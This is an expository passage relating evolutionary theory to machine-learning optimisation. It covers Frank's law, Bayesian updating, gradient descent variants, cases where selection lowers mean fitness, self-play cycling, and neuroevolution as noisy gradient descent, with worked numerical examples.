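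### Bayesian updating as selection among hypotheses

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising probabilities when new data arrive. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, and its likelihood is the probability it gives to the data. The revised, or posterior, probability is:

posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ average likelihood

Bayesian updating follows the multiplication rule for one generation of selection, with hypotheses as types, probabilities as frequencies and likelihoods as fitnesses. Relative fitness is then the likelihood divided by the average likelihood. The comparison is older than Frank's law, and Frank cites a 2009 paper by Harper for it.

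Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both hypotheses have a prior of 0.5. The coin is tossed once and lands heads. The likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.2, and their average is 0.5. Dividing each likelihood by this average gives relative fitnesses of 1.6 and 0.4, and multiplying these by the priors gives posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2.

The coin's chance of heads, θ, averaged over the hypotheses, rises from 0.5 to 0.68. The prior variance of θ is 0.09 and the slope of relative fitness on θ is 2, so their product, Mf, is 0.18, which accounts for the whole change. The bias is zero because updating changes the probability of each hypothesis but not its value of θ. Fisher's theorem also holds, since the average likelihood of heads rises by 36%, matching the variance in relative fitness of 0.36.

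Like a missing type under the replicator equation, a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, however well it fits the data.

The same formula works for a continuous range of hypotheses. Suppose an engineer estimates a room's temperature at 20 degrees, with a variance of 4, and a thermometer with an error variance of 2 reads 23. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, changes the estimate by:

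4 × (23 − 20) ÷ (4 + 2) = 2 degrees

Frank identifies the prior variance, 4, as the metric and the remaining factor, 0.5, as the force. This force is the slope of the logarithm of the average likelihood with respect to the prior mean. The filter therefore follows the Lande equation exactly, with perfect inheritance and with likelihood in place of fitness.

Exact updating requires the average likelihood, which is hard to calculate when there are many hypotheses. Variational Bayes instead searches for the probabilities q̂ that maximize:

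Σ q̂ ln(likelihood) − Σ q̂ ln(q̂/q)

Here q is the prior. In the coin example, moving from the prior to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the first sum by 0.42 and the relative entropy, which is subtracted from it, by 0.19. Putting all the probability on the better hypothesis would raise both by 0.69, so it would be no improvement on the prior. Frank shows that the gain in the first sum and the relative entropy correspond to the two terms of the Price equation. Multiplicative weights makes the same trade-off when the payoff is log-likelihood and the learning rate is 1.

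### Gradient descent, Newton's method, momentum and Adam

Frank's classification of training algorithms treats performance as the negative of the loss, so the force points toward lower loss:

| Method | Metric M | Force f | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance matrix of the traits | Regression slopes of relative fitness | Differences between parents and offspring |
| Bayesian updating | Covariance matrix of the prior | Regression slopes of relative likelihood | None |
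| Gradient descent | Learning rate, the same for every parameter | Gradient at one point | None |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature matrix | Gradient at one point | None |
| Momentum | Learning rate × (1 − u) | Current gradient | Learning rate × u × average of past gradients |
| Adam | Learning rate ÷ root of the average squared gradient | Current gradient | M × u ÷ (1 − u) × average of past gradients |

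The number u, between 0 and 1, is the weight that momentum and Adam give to past gradients. In SGD, the error from using a random batch goes into ξ. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, is another form of bias.

In the earlier example, with the loss (θ − 3)² at θ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moved θ by 0.4. The force is 4 and the curvature is 2, so Newton's method has a metric of 1/2 and moves θ by 2, to the minimum. With momentum, if u is 0.9 and past gradients average 5, the force moves θ by 0.04 and the bias moves it by 0.45. More than nine tenths of the step counts as bias, although all of it comes from gradients of the same loss.

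The boundary between the kinds of bias is also partly a matter of choice. Frank assigns ordinary momentum to γ, the bias unrelated to performance, but Adam's momentum to Cβ, the bias related to performance. Yet he calculates that Adam's step is proportional to the ordinary momentum step multiplied by Adam's metric.

### From a population to a single parameter vector

The first two rows of the table describe populations, and the other four describe a single setting of the parameters. Frank connects them by letting the population shrink around its mean. For example, suppose fitness is θ³ and half of the population lies slightly below θ = 1 and half slightly above:

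| Distance from 1 | Slope of relative fitness | Variance | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 2.92 | 0.01 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

As the variance approaches zero, the regression slope approaches 3, the gradient of log fitness at θ = 1, but the change in the mean also approaches zero. Getting a training algorithm for a single parameter vector requires replacing the covariance matrix with another metric.

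Frank defends this replacement by pointing out that M, f, b and ξ are enough to calculate the change in the mean without the full list of frequencies, so the formula works equally well if M comes from somewhere else. That is true for one step, but in the next generation a population's covariance matrix depends on what selection, mutation and inheritance did to the distribution, while Newton's method recalculates the curvature at the new point.

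He also argues that inverse curvature is often a good choice of metric. If the penalty for a step is half its squared length, as measured by M⁻¹, then the step Mf maximizes the first-order gain minus the penalty. But this holds for every positive definite M (one that always turns a vector by less than 90 degrees), so a particular M needs its own justification. In Newton's method, M is justified because the penalty matches the actual curvature of the loss.

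The natural gradient's metric, the inverse Fisher information matrix, requires a probability distribution over alternative parameter values. A single network doesn't have one, and Frank acknowledges that supplying one requires "an arbitrary assumption". He suggests weighting each alternative by the exponential of its performance. For the loss (θ − 3)², this gives a bell curve centered on 3 with a variance of 1/2, and that variance is the metric in Newton's method.

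A real population with that variance would still not behave like Newton's method. If log fitness is −(θ − 3)² and a normal population has mean 1 and variance 1/2, the regression slope is 2, because the regression averages over a wide range of θ. The mean therefore moves by 1, half as far as Newton's step. Newton's method uses the metric of a wide population and the slope of an extremely narrow one, and no single normal population has both.

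The unification is therefore exact for selection and Bayesian updating, where M and f come from the same distribution. For a single parameter vector, it preserves the form of the step and the guarantee that a small step along Mf does not reduce performance, but not selection's dependence on existing variation. Frank recognizes this difference, noting that evolution sets the metric M in biology, whereas engineers choose it.

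Frank suggests that the history of a training run can partly substitute for a population, because the Adam optimizer builds its metric from gradients at many earlier parameter settings. But those settings do not compete with one another, so the comparison is looser than the one with Bayesian updating.

### Is the law only notation?

Frank says the law is not an empirical hypothesis, and at the end of his derivation he calls it "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". For any change and any choice of M and f, the bias and noise terms can account for the remainder.

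Even without bias and noise, the form Mf excludes very few learning rules. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves that if a small enough update lowers a smooth loss, it equals a positive definite matrix times the negative gradient. For example, if the negative gradient is (1, 0) and an algorithm moves by (1, 5), almost sideways, the positive definite matrix [[1, 5], [5, 26]] turns the first vector into the second. The result extends to learning rules that sometimes raise the loss, as long as the loss falls over a longer window.

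Shoji and colleagues also show how to make the description more informative by calculating which matrix produces a given step with the least uneven stretching. For a step 45 degrees from steepest descent, this matrix stretches one direction about 6 times as much as another. For the step (1, 5), the ratio is about 102. Claiming that an algorithm's metric is close to a measured covariance matrix or to inverse curvature is therefore substantial, while claiming only that it has some metric is not.

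The division into force and metric isn't unique either. Frank also analyzes Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method for estimating unknown functions. For one measurement at one point, the calculation is the same as in the thermometer example, but he uses the variance after the update as the metric. With the example's numbers, the metric is 4/3 and the force is 3/2, so their product is still 2 degrees.

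Grimmer accepts that the unification is genuine but calls the law "taxonomic rather than generative". The law does not specify a fitness landscape, a mode of reproduction or a pattern of mortality that would make a population follow a given algorithm. It also does not determine whether evolution could follow that algorithm. For example, Adam's momentum keeps moving the parameters when the gradient is zero, whereas in Grimmer's theory a population without selection can move only by drift.

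Grimmer's theory can exclude ordinary Adam because it assumes that mutations have no average direction. The Price equation makes no such assumption, and its transmission term can hold any systematic change, so Adam fits Frank's law. The criticism that the law only classifies algorithms seems right, since it is so general that it can't rule any of them out.

Frank defends the law, as he does the Price equation, by pointing to the connections it reveals. The match between the Kalman filter and the Lande equation is a good example, because results about one can carry over to the other. Frank also hopes that such similarities will suggest better training algorithms, though he does not develop or test a new one.

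The notation can also clarify claims about learning. Frank discusses a simplified version of a 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, in which each organism inherits a string of 20 bits and only one string has high fitness. A random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, so the organisms in a small population normally all have the same fitness, and the force is zero. If organisms can randomly change their bits during their lives, those that start closer to the target are more likely to reach it, so fitness rises as the inherited string gets closer to the target. Offspring inherit only the original string, so learning changes the force but adds nothing to the bias. If they also inherited the learned bits, those changes would count as bias.

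## When selection fails to raise mean fitness

In a passage that Frank quotes, Sewall Wright named the effects of mutation as the only exception to a population's climb up his adaptive landscape. Population geneticists have since found many others. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch separates two claims in Wright's picture, either of which can fail without the other. The first is that selection moves a population toward higher mean fitness, and the second is that a population comes to rest only at a peak.

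### One gene with constant fitnesses

Both claims hold for a single gene in a large, randomly mating population if genotypes differ only in survival and their fitnesses never change. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (Bürger, 2013) reviews the proofs that mean fitness then rises every generation until the population reaches equilibrium, which rules out cycles and chaos. This holds however strong selection is, so a population cannot overshoot its peak.

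The peak is only the best that the existing alleles can achieve under random mating. The sickle-cell allele, for example, protects people with one copy against malaria but causes severe disease in people with two. If fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one and 0.2 with two, the allele settles at a frequency of 11%, where mean fitness is 0.91. A population of heterozygotes would have a mean fitness of 1, but their children would not all be heterozygotes. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, points out that a new allele could take over if it gave a fitness of 1 both in two copies and when paired with either old allele.

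### Frequency dependence

In the prisoner's dilemma, two individuals each cooperate or defect. Suppose each has 3 offspring if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator has none and the defector has 5. Offspring inherit their parent's behavior, and individuals meet at random.

If 90% of the population cooperates, cooperators average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 offspring and defectors average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Mean fitness is 2.89. After one generation of selection, cooperators fall to 84% of the population and mean fitness falls to about 2.82.

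Fisher's theorem still holds. If each type had kept its old fitness, mean fitness would have risen by 0.11, which is the variance in fitness divided by the mean. But both types now meet more defectors, which lowers mean fitness by 0.19. Grafen excludes this decrease from the effect of selection because selection acts without foresight. This is a reasonable definition of selection, but the population still has fewer offspring.

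At 90% cooperation, an individual that switched from defecting to cooperating would lose 1.9 offspring, while its partner would gain 3.1 on average. Mean fitness therefore increases with cooperation, at a rate of 3.1 − 1.9 = 1.2. But when individuals meet at random, selection responds only to the cooperator's own loss of 1.9, so cooperation declines until everyone defects and mean fitness falls to 1.

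Selection still climbs a function in this example. If d is the frequency of defectors, their fitness advantage is 2 − d, which is the slope of 2d − d²/2. As d goes from 0 to 1, this function rises from 0 to 1.5 while mean fitness falls from 3 to 1. *Fluctuation Domains in Adaptive Evolution* (2010) constructs landscapes for a single continuous trait similarly, by integrating the selection gradient along the trait axis. The construction always works for two types because their frequencies can only move along a line, but the height of the resulting landscape need not measure how well the population is doing.

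Selection can also leave a population below a peak in mean fitness. Grafen simulates the hawk-dove game, in which hawks fight over resources and doves share them. With Grafen's payoffs, a population of only doves would average 6.25 offspring before crowding. Selection instead leads to a Nash equilibrium with equal numbers of hawks and doves and an average of about 5.63.

Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, analyze a hypercycle, a ring of three types in which each helps the next to reproduce. With their parameters, mean fitness has a maximum of 0.101, but the population settles at a different mixture of types, where mean fitness is 0.098. If a population started at the maximum, it would move away and its mean fitness would fall.

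### Cycles

With three types, there may be no function that selection increases. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, every win is someone else's loss, so the mean payoff is always zero. Bratus and colleagues explain this by splitting the payoff table into a symmetric part, which determines mean fitness, and an antisymmetric part, which does not affect it. The table for rock-paper-scissors has only the antisymmetric part.

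Suppose half the population plays rock, a quarter plays paper and a quarter plays scissors. Rock has a payoff of 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25, so paper spreads at the expense of scissors. Once paper is common, scissors does better, and then rock. Under the replicator equation, the product of the three frequencies never changes, and the population cycles around the point where all three are equally common. No function of the frequencies, including mean fitness, can rise throughout the cycle, because it must return to its starting value when the population returns to its starting frequencies.

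When generations are separate, the frequencies spiral outward instead of circling. If fitness is 1 plus a tenth of the payoff, one generation multiplies the product of the frequencies by 1 × 1.025 × 0.975, or about 0.9994. The product keeps shrinking, so the rarest type becomes rarer on each circuit, and a finite population would eventually lose it.

Male side-blotched lizards play a version of this game. Orange-throated males take large territories from blue-throated ones. Yellow-throated males look like females and mate unnoticed in the orange males' territories, but blue males guard their mates against them. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* confirmed the cyclic pattern using records of one natural population from 1990 to 2013 and experimental populations. Color differences do not always produce such a game. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior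 and space use* reports no comparable differences in behavior among the color types of the common wall lizard.

### Recombination between interacting genes

Mean fitness can fall even when every genotype has a constant fitness. P.A.P. Moran proved this in 1964 for two genes. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, also credits Moran with showing that allele frequencies alone do not determine mean fitness and that the population's equilibria are not generally stationary points of mean fitness.

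Suppose individuals that are heterozygous at both genes have a fitness of 1 and all others have 0.8. The population starts with only two kinds of chromosome, AB and ab, in equal numbers, and the genes recombine freely:

| Generation | Frequency of A and B | Double heterozygotes | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.900 |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 0.860 |
| 2 | 50% | 26% | 0.852 |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 25% | 0.850 |

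Double heterozygotes survive best, but recombination in them produces Ab and aB chromosomes, which make double heterozygotes rarer in the next generation. Allele frequencies never change, so the selection part of Fisher's theorem is zero. The equilibrium is stable even though its mean fitness is the lowest possible for these allele frequencies.

With two genes, selection and recombination can also produce endless cycles, even without frequency dependence. Akin (1982) found stable cycles of this kind in *Cycling in Simple Genetic Systems*. Edhan and colleagues' proof that haploid populations with linked genes converge therefore cannot extend to all diploid populations.

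Bürger notes that such cycles require selection and recombination of similar strength. If the genes' effects on fitness simply add up, mean fitness rises until the population reaches equilibrium. Weak selection also prevents cycles, provided that no equilibrium is on the borderline between stable and unstable. *Stable cycling in quasi-linkage equilibrium* (2019) states this condition explicitly. Under these conditions, the population approximately climbs the gradient of mean fitness, as in the model of Chastain and colleagues. Moran's result is a serious objection to the claim that selection always raises mean fitness, but a weaker objection to treating selection as hill climbing when fitness differences are small and genes are not closely linked.

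### Segregation distortion

Grafen notes that Fisher's theorem assumes Mendelian inheritance, in which a heterozygote passes on each of its two alleles equally often. Some genes break this rule. House mice sometimes carry a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it. A heterozygous male may pass it to 90% or more of his offspring. Many versions of the haplotype kill embryos that inherit two copies.

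Suppose the transmission rate is 90% in males and the normal 50% in females, and that one copy is harmless. The frequency of a rare t haplotype then grows by a factor of (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.4 per generation. It stops spreading when two thirds of adults carry it. By then a fifth of all embryos die, so mean survival has fallen from 1 to 0.8. Wild mice carry the t haplotype less often than this model predicts, but an allele really can spread by increasing its own share of the offspring while reducing how many survive.

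### Mutation load

Suppose the fittest type has a fitness of 1, and 1% of its offspring mutate to a type with a fitness of 0.9. Each generation multiplies the fittest type's frequency by 0.99 ÷ mean fitness, so its frequency can be steady only when mean fitness is 0.99. If the population begins with no mutants, its mean fitness therefore falls from 1 to 0.99. Biologists call this loss the mutation load. The load would be the same if the mutants had a fitness of 0.5, because selection would keep them rarer, at 2% of the population instead of 10%.

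*Bistability in two-locus models with selection, mutation, and recombination* (2010) finds that when two genes each mutate at rate μ and recombination is very frequent, mean fitness approaches 1 − 2μ times the fitness of the best genotype. Mutation load can be extreme in viruses. In laboratory cultures, the drug ribavirin causes poliovirus to make more copying errors, and far fewer of the resulting viruses can infect cells.

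With mutation, a population can still climb a hill, but the hill's height is no longer mean fitness alone. Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2023), in *Selection-recombination-mutation dynamics*, study two genes with weak selection and weak mutation. If the genes mutate independently, the population climbs a function that is mean fitness plus one term for each allele. Each term is proportional to the mutation rate toward that allele times the logarithm of the allele's frequency. The term falls without limit as the allele disappears, so every allele is present at the peak.

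If mutation at one gene depends on the allele at the other, there may be no such function. Chakraborty and Chakraborty give an example in which chromosomes mutate in a cycle, from AB to Ab to ab to aB and back to AB. For some mutation rates, the allele frequencies oscillate forever.

### Evolutionary branching

Selection can also lead a population to a point where almost any change would be an improvement. Suppose birds with different beak sizes eat different seeds. A rare mutant's growth rate is:

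1 − C × K(common size) ÷ K(mutant size)

K is the number of birds that the seeds for a given beak size can support. C is the strength of competition between two birds, which is 1 when their beaks are the same size and falls as the difference in size grows. Let both be bell curves, K with a peak at size 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and C with a standard deviation of 1.

If most birds have size 2, mutants of size 1.5 increase in number at a rate of 0.29 and mutants of size 2.5 decline at a rate of 0.17, so the population evolves toward size 0. Once most birds have size 0, they only replace themselves, while mutants of size 1 and −1 both increase at a rate of 0.31 because they face much less competition, though their food supply is slightly poorer. The population then splits into two groups that evolve apart.

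Adding up the selection gradient gives a landscape with a peak at 0, and the population climbs it. But within that population, individuals at 0 have lower fitness than those with any nearby beak size. Birch points out that such branching points are stable in that populations converge on them, but unstable in that nearby mutants can invade. In laboratory experiments, *Escherichia coli* grown on a mixture of glucose and acetate have split in a similar way into two types, one of which switches to acetate faster when the glucose runs out.

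### Evolutionary suicide

Selection can even drive a population extinct. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, half of all offspring die before breeding, regardless of type. The population then replaces itself only if mean fitness is at least 2, which requires about 38% cooperators. Selection still favors defectors below this level, since the deaths do not change the relative fitness of the two types. The population shrinks, and once only defectors remain, it halves every generation.

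Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. It has happened in laboratory populations of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When starved, its cells gather and cooperate to form spores. Some mutants contribute little to this process but form more than their share of the spores when mixed with cooperators. In the experiments, some of these mutants spread until too few cooperators remained to make spores, and the population collapsed.

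### When the training loss rises

Training can also increase a fixed loss function if its steps are too large. For the loss (θ − 3)², a step with a learning rate of 1.1 takes θ from 1 to 5.4 and raises the loss from 4 to 5.76. A step increases a quadratic loss whenever the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2.

Neural networks often train close to this limit. When researchers use all the training data at every step, the largest curvature tends to grow until it is about 2 divided by the learning rate. The loss then fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods, a regime known as the edge of stability. A small enough learning rate would prevent the temporary increases in loss, but smaller steps would not stop mean fitness from falling in the prisoner's dilemma, where it falls even in continuous time.

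### Training without a fixed objective

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself, so its expected score depends on an opponent that is also changing. Suppose two learners both cooperate with probability 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, and each follows the gradient of its own payoff. The slope of each learner's payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −1.9, the same as under selection. Both learn to defect, and their average payoff falls from 2.89 to 1. If each instead followed the gradient of their combined payoff, the slope would be +1.2 and cooperation would increase.

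Generative adversarial networks can cycle during training. A generator network produces images, and a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each network's loss depends on the other's current parameters. In a standard toy version, one player changes x to lower the product xy and the other changes y to raise it. With infinitely small steps, they circle the point (0, 0) forever. With a learning rate of 0.1, each simultaneous step increases the squared distance from that point by 1%, so the players spiral outward, as the population does in rock-paper-scissors with separate generations.

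Engineers can reduce cycling by continuing to train a program against old opponents. Google DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, against a league that included its own past versions. Averaging strategies over time also helps in two-player zero-sum games. If both players use a method with low regret, such as multiplicative weights with a small learning rate, their average strategies approach an equilibrium even when their current strategies keep circling.

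A learner whose objective depends on its own current state can still have a function to climb. In the shared-interest game that Hwang and Hwang analyzed, for example, a language model's average reward for agreeing with itself rises steadily even if its accuracy falls. When a model generates its own training data, its objective, the average reward, is still a fixed function of its parameters if the grader and the tasks stay fixed.

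### Which failures are peculiar to biology

The declines caused by recombination and segregation distortion come from the way organisms inherit genes. Ordinary training has no counterpart, because each step starts from the whole parameter vector that the last step produced. Mutation load has a loose counterpart in weight decay, which also shifts the point where the process settles. With the loss (θ − 3)² and a decay term of 0.1θ added to the gradient, training settles at θ = 2.86 instead of 3. Unlike mutation in a population, weight decay can be turned off.

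Frequency dependence is a biological name for a more general problem. Whenever the payoff of a change depends on the current state of the learners or the population, following individual payoffs can lower the average or lead to endless cycles. Evolutionary branching and evolutionary suicide have the same origin, but branching also requires a population that can divide, and suicide requires population size to depend on fitness. A single network lacks both. Training a network on a fixed dataset with a fixed loss avoids all of these failures, so the closest biological comparison is selection with constant fitnesses.

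## Mutation and selection in a single lineage as noisy gradient descent

Most of the equations so far describe populations that already contain variation. Suppose instead that nearly all members of a population have the same genotype, and that each new mutant either dies out or replaces the existing type before the next one appears. The population then behaves like a single point that takes small random steps, some of which selection keeps. A neural network is also a single point, so this process is easier to compare with training. If the landscape is fixed and the mutations are small, the point follows the gradient on average, although nothing computes a gradient.

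### Mutating a network's weights

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues prove this correspondence for neural networks in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. Their algorithm mutates every weight at once by adding an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the loss does not rise, the algorithm keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old weights. The larger the constant β, the fewer harmful mutations survive. Physicists have used this procedure, the Metropolis rule, to simulate particles since the 1950s.

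The average step is easiest to calculate for a single weight. Let g be the slope of the loss, and suppose it is positive, so that increases in the weight are harmful. A small mutation ε changes the loss by about gε. If the algorithm kept every mutation, the average step would be zero, but it rejects harmful ones with probability of about βgε. The rejected steps would have contributed ε × βgε, averaged over the harmful half of the mutations. The average of ε² over all mutations is σ², and the harmful half supplies half of that, so:

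average step = −(βσ²/2) × g

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, and the same formula holds for each weight in a large network. Individual steps scatter around the average with a variance of about σ² per weight. The scatter is white noise, which is independent from one step to the next, and in this case it is also independent across weights.

For the loss (θ − 3)² at θ = 1, with σ = 0.001 and β = 10, the slope is −4, so the average step is 0.00002, while a typical single step is fifty times as large. But average progress grows in proportion to the number of mutations, while the scatter grows only with the square root of that number. After 10,000 mutations, θ has risen by nearly 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 between runs.

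Whitelam and colleagues also consider an infinite β, where the algorithm keeps every mutation that does not raise the loss and rejects the rest. Small improvements are kept as reliably as large ones, so the length of the average step no longer depends on the steepness of the slope. The average step is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, in the direction of steepest descent. With σ = 0.001, θ moves by an average of 0.0004 per mutation whether the slope is −4 or −0.04. This amounts to gradient descent with the gradient rescaled to length 1.

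### Noise that smaller mutations do not remove

Whitelam and colleagues conclude that the average over many runs is equivalent to gradient descent without noise. For finite β, this equivalence requires a further condition. Reducing σ leaves the runs just as scattered, because if σ is ten times smaller, the algorithm takes a hundred times as many steps to make the same progress, and each step has a hundredth of the variance. Only a larger β brings the runs closer together.

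The scatter matters because the average slope across runs can differ from the slope at their average position. For example, if the loss is θ⁴ and half the runs are at 0.5 and half at 1.5, their average slope is 7, but the slope at their average position, θ = 1, is 4. The average position therefore follows gradient descent only if the loss is quadratic or the runs stay close together. When the algorithm keeps only improvements, smaller mutations reduce the scatter, so this difference disappears as mutation size approaches zero.

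The long-run behavior also differs from that of gradient descent, because with a finite β the weights never settle. The time they spend near any setting is proportional to e^(−β × loss). For the loss (θ − 3)² and β = 10, this gives a bell curve around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.22. An algorithm that keeps only improvements can settle, but possibly in a poor local minimum.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the improvements-only version on a network with 90 parameters, which learned to reproduce a sine wave. Each run went through ten million mutations, with a standard deviation of about 0.0000025, and was compared with one million steps of normalized gradient descent. Individual runs fluctuated around the gradient descent path, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average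 of 100 runs was nearly identical to the network that gradient descent produced. The results no longer matched when the mutations were a thousand times larger.

One test used the Metropolis rule with β = 1,000 on a network with 256 hidden nodes. Single runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs roughly followed it. In all these tests, the loss was calculated on the same data at every step, so none involved the batch noise of SGD.

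### Rare mutations and the canonical equation

Mutations spread through a population by a rule similar to the Metropolis rule, but not identical to it. *The Dynamical Theory of Coevolution* (Dieckmann and Law, 1996) considers a large asexual population whose members nearly all share one trait value. A single mutant has birth rate b and death rate d. Its descendants escape early extinction with probability 1 − d/b if b is greater than d, and always die out if b is less than or equal to d. A mutant with a birth rate of 1 and a death rate of 0.98 therefore has a 2% chance of escaping early extinction. For small advantages, the chance is proportional to b − d, the mutant's growth rate while it is rare.

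Harmful mutations therefore contribute nothing, and beneficial ones succeed in proportion to their benefit. Averaging over mutations again produces σ²/2 times a slope. Multiplying by the number of mutants born per unit of time gives the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics:

rate of change of the trait = ½ × mutation probability × population size × σ² × selection gradient

The mutation probability is per birth, and σ² is the variance of the mutations' effects on the trait. The selection gradient here is the slope of the mutant's growth rate with respect to its own trait, with the other members' trait held fixed.

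Suppose a population has 1,000 members, one birth in a million produces a mutant, σ is 0.01 and the selection gradient is 1. If each member gives birth once per generation, a mutant appears about every 1,000 generations and has an average 0.4% chance of taking over. A successful mutation appears about every 250,000 generations and takes roughly 1,000 to spread, so successful mutations almost never overlap. In a population of a million, one would appear about every 250 generations and take about 2,000 to spread, so several would be spreading at once, which violates the assumption that they don't overlap.

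Mathematicians have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *From stochastic, individual-based models to the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics* (2015) takes the limits of large populations, rare mutations and small steps simultaneously instead of one after another. *Convergence of population processes with small and frequent mutations* (2023) derives the equation for frequent mutations in a population of constant size, provided the mutations' effects are small, but not too small relative to the population size.

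The canonical equation also applies when the fitness landscape, and therefore the selection gradient, changes as the population or its competitors evolve. Dieckmann and Law simulated the evolution of body size in a predator and its prey. Depending on the parameters, the sizes stabilized, the sizes cycled indefinitely, or the predator went extinct. With several traits, the covariance matrix of new mutations multiplies the gradient. This matrix is a preconditioner like G in the Lande equation, except that G describes variation already in the population.

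Real mutations also have a finite size, which slows evolution near an optimum. Once the population's distance x from the optimum is smaller than a typical mutation, most mutations overshoot. The share of mutations that are useful is then proportional to x, their advantage to x² and their length to x, so the speed of approach is proportional to x⁴. The distance therefore shrinks as the inverse cube root of time, and getting ten times closer takes a thousand times as long. Dieckmann and Law's simulations produced an exponent of −0.315, close to the predicted −1/3. Gradient descent near a quadratic minimum instead removes a constant fraction of the distance at each step.

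### Small populations

In a small population, harmful mutations sometimes spread by chance. Champagnat and Lambert (2007), in *Evolution of discrete populations and the canonical diffusion of adaptive dynamics*, first make mutations rare and then make them small. In the limit, the trait moves along the gradient of the fixation probability (the chance that a mutant takes over), with random noise added. The covariance matrix of new mutations affects both the movement along the gradient and the noise.

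The result has the same form as Whitelam and colleagues' equation for finite β, and in a standard model with constant population size, the population size n plays the role of β. A mutant with a very small advantage s takes over with a probability of about 1/n + s/2. If n is 100, a mutation with an advantage of 0.002 has a 1.1% chance of taking over, and an equally harmful one has a 0.9% chance. Averaging over mutations gives the same ratio of gradient to noise as the Metropolis rule with β = n. Grimmer's objection that the Metropolis rule comes from physics therefore matters less when mutations are rare and small, because the biological rule leads to the same equation.

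### Gillespie–Orr algorithms

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, starts from a model by the geneticists Gillespie and Orr in which a well-adapted population faces a changed environment and few possible mutations are improvements. The paper's algorithms test random changes to a network's parameters separately and keep the best one instead of averaging them.

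They prove that the best mutant approaches the SGD step as the number of mutants goes to infinity and their distance from the parent goes to zero. Within a tiny ball around the current parameters, the loss is almost linear, so its lowest point lies on the edge of the ball in the direction of steepest descent. Because the algorithm scores all the mutants on the same batch of data, it follows the gradient of that batch and has the same batch noise as SGD. Whitelam and colleagues' result does not include this noise. However, the proof sets the ball's radius to the learning rate times the length of the gradient, which a gradient-free algorithm does not compute. With a fixed radius, the algorithm becomes normalized gradient descent.

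A large network would also require far too many mutants. Kucharavy and colleagues' formula gives a chance of less than one in 10³⁰ that a random direction in 100 dimensions lies within 30 degrees of the gradient. They argue that training needs much less precision because batch gradients point in widely different directions. In their tests, the most common angle between the updates from two batches of four images was 80 degrees.

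They then trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. With only 20 mutants per step and settings copied from SGD, the network passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps, compared with 10% for guessing. This shows that the method can learn, but not that it follows SGD, because in that many dimensions the best of 20 random directions is still typically about 89 degrees from the gradient. Two updates 80 degrees apart are much more similar, with a cosine of about 0.17 instead of 0.02.

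In the experiments, about half of all random mutations improved a freshly initialized network, but every mutation harmed a fully trained one. Wherever the gradient is not zero, half of all sufficiently small mutations improve the network. If nearly all mutations are harmful, either they are too large for the small-mutation limit to apply or the network is already at a minimum.

### Are flat minima more general or more robust?

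A minimum is flat if the loss hardly changes when the parameters change slightly. Many researchers have suggested that the noise in SGD leads networks to flat minima, and that such networks do better on new data. Organisms on a flat fitness peak tolerate mutations, often because they have redundant ways to perform a function. Kucharavy and colleagues propose that flat minima in networks likewise reflect redundancy, which makes the networks robust but not necessarily better at generalizing.

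To test this, they trained networks on eight of the ten digits and later introduced the other two. Networks at flatter minima performed better on corrupted images, but they did no better on the new digits, and they learned them no faster once their better performance on the old digits was taken into account.

This is weak evidence against the usual claim, which mainly concerns new examples of familiar categories. The flat networks were also trained with smaller batches and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Either of these, rather than flatness, could have caused the robustness. The limit theorem does not imply the proposal, which is an analogy that suggested an experiment.

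### Sourbut's proof

Oliver Sourbut gave a more general argument on the LessWrong forum. In this model, a parent produces one exact copy and one mutant, one of which becomes the next parent. The mutant's chance of being selected must never fall as its fitness advantage rises, but the selection rule can otherwise take almost any form. Sourbut assumes a fixed fitness function, a genome made of continuous numbers, mutations that are equally likely in every direction, and no gene mixing. In the limit as mutation size goes to zero, the average step points exactly along the fitness gradient.

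The proof relies on symmetry. The fitness effect of a tiny mutation depends only on its length and its angle to the gradient. Every mutation that points to one side of the gradient has an equally likely and equally fit mirror image on the other side, so the sideways parts cancel. Selection keeps uphill mutations more often than downhill ones, so the uphill parts do not cancel.

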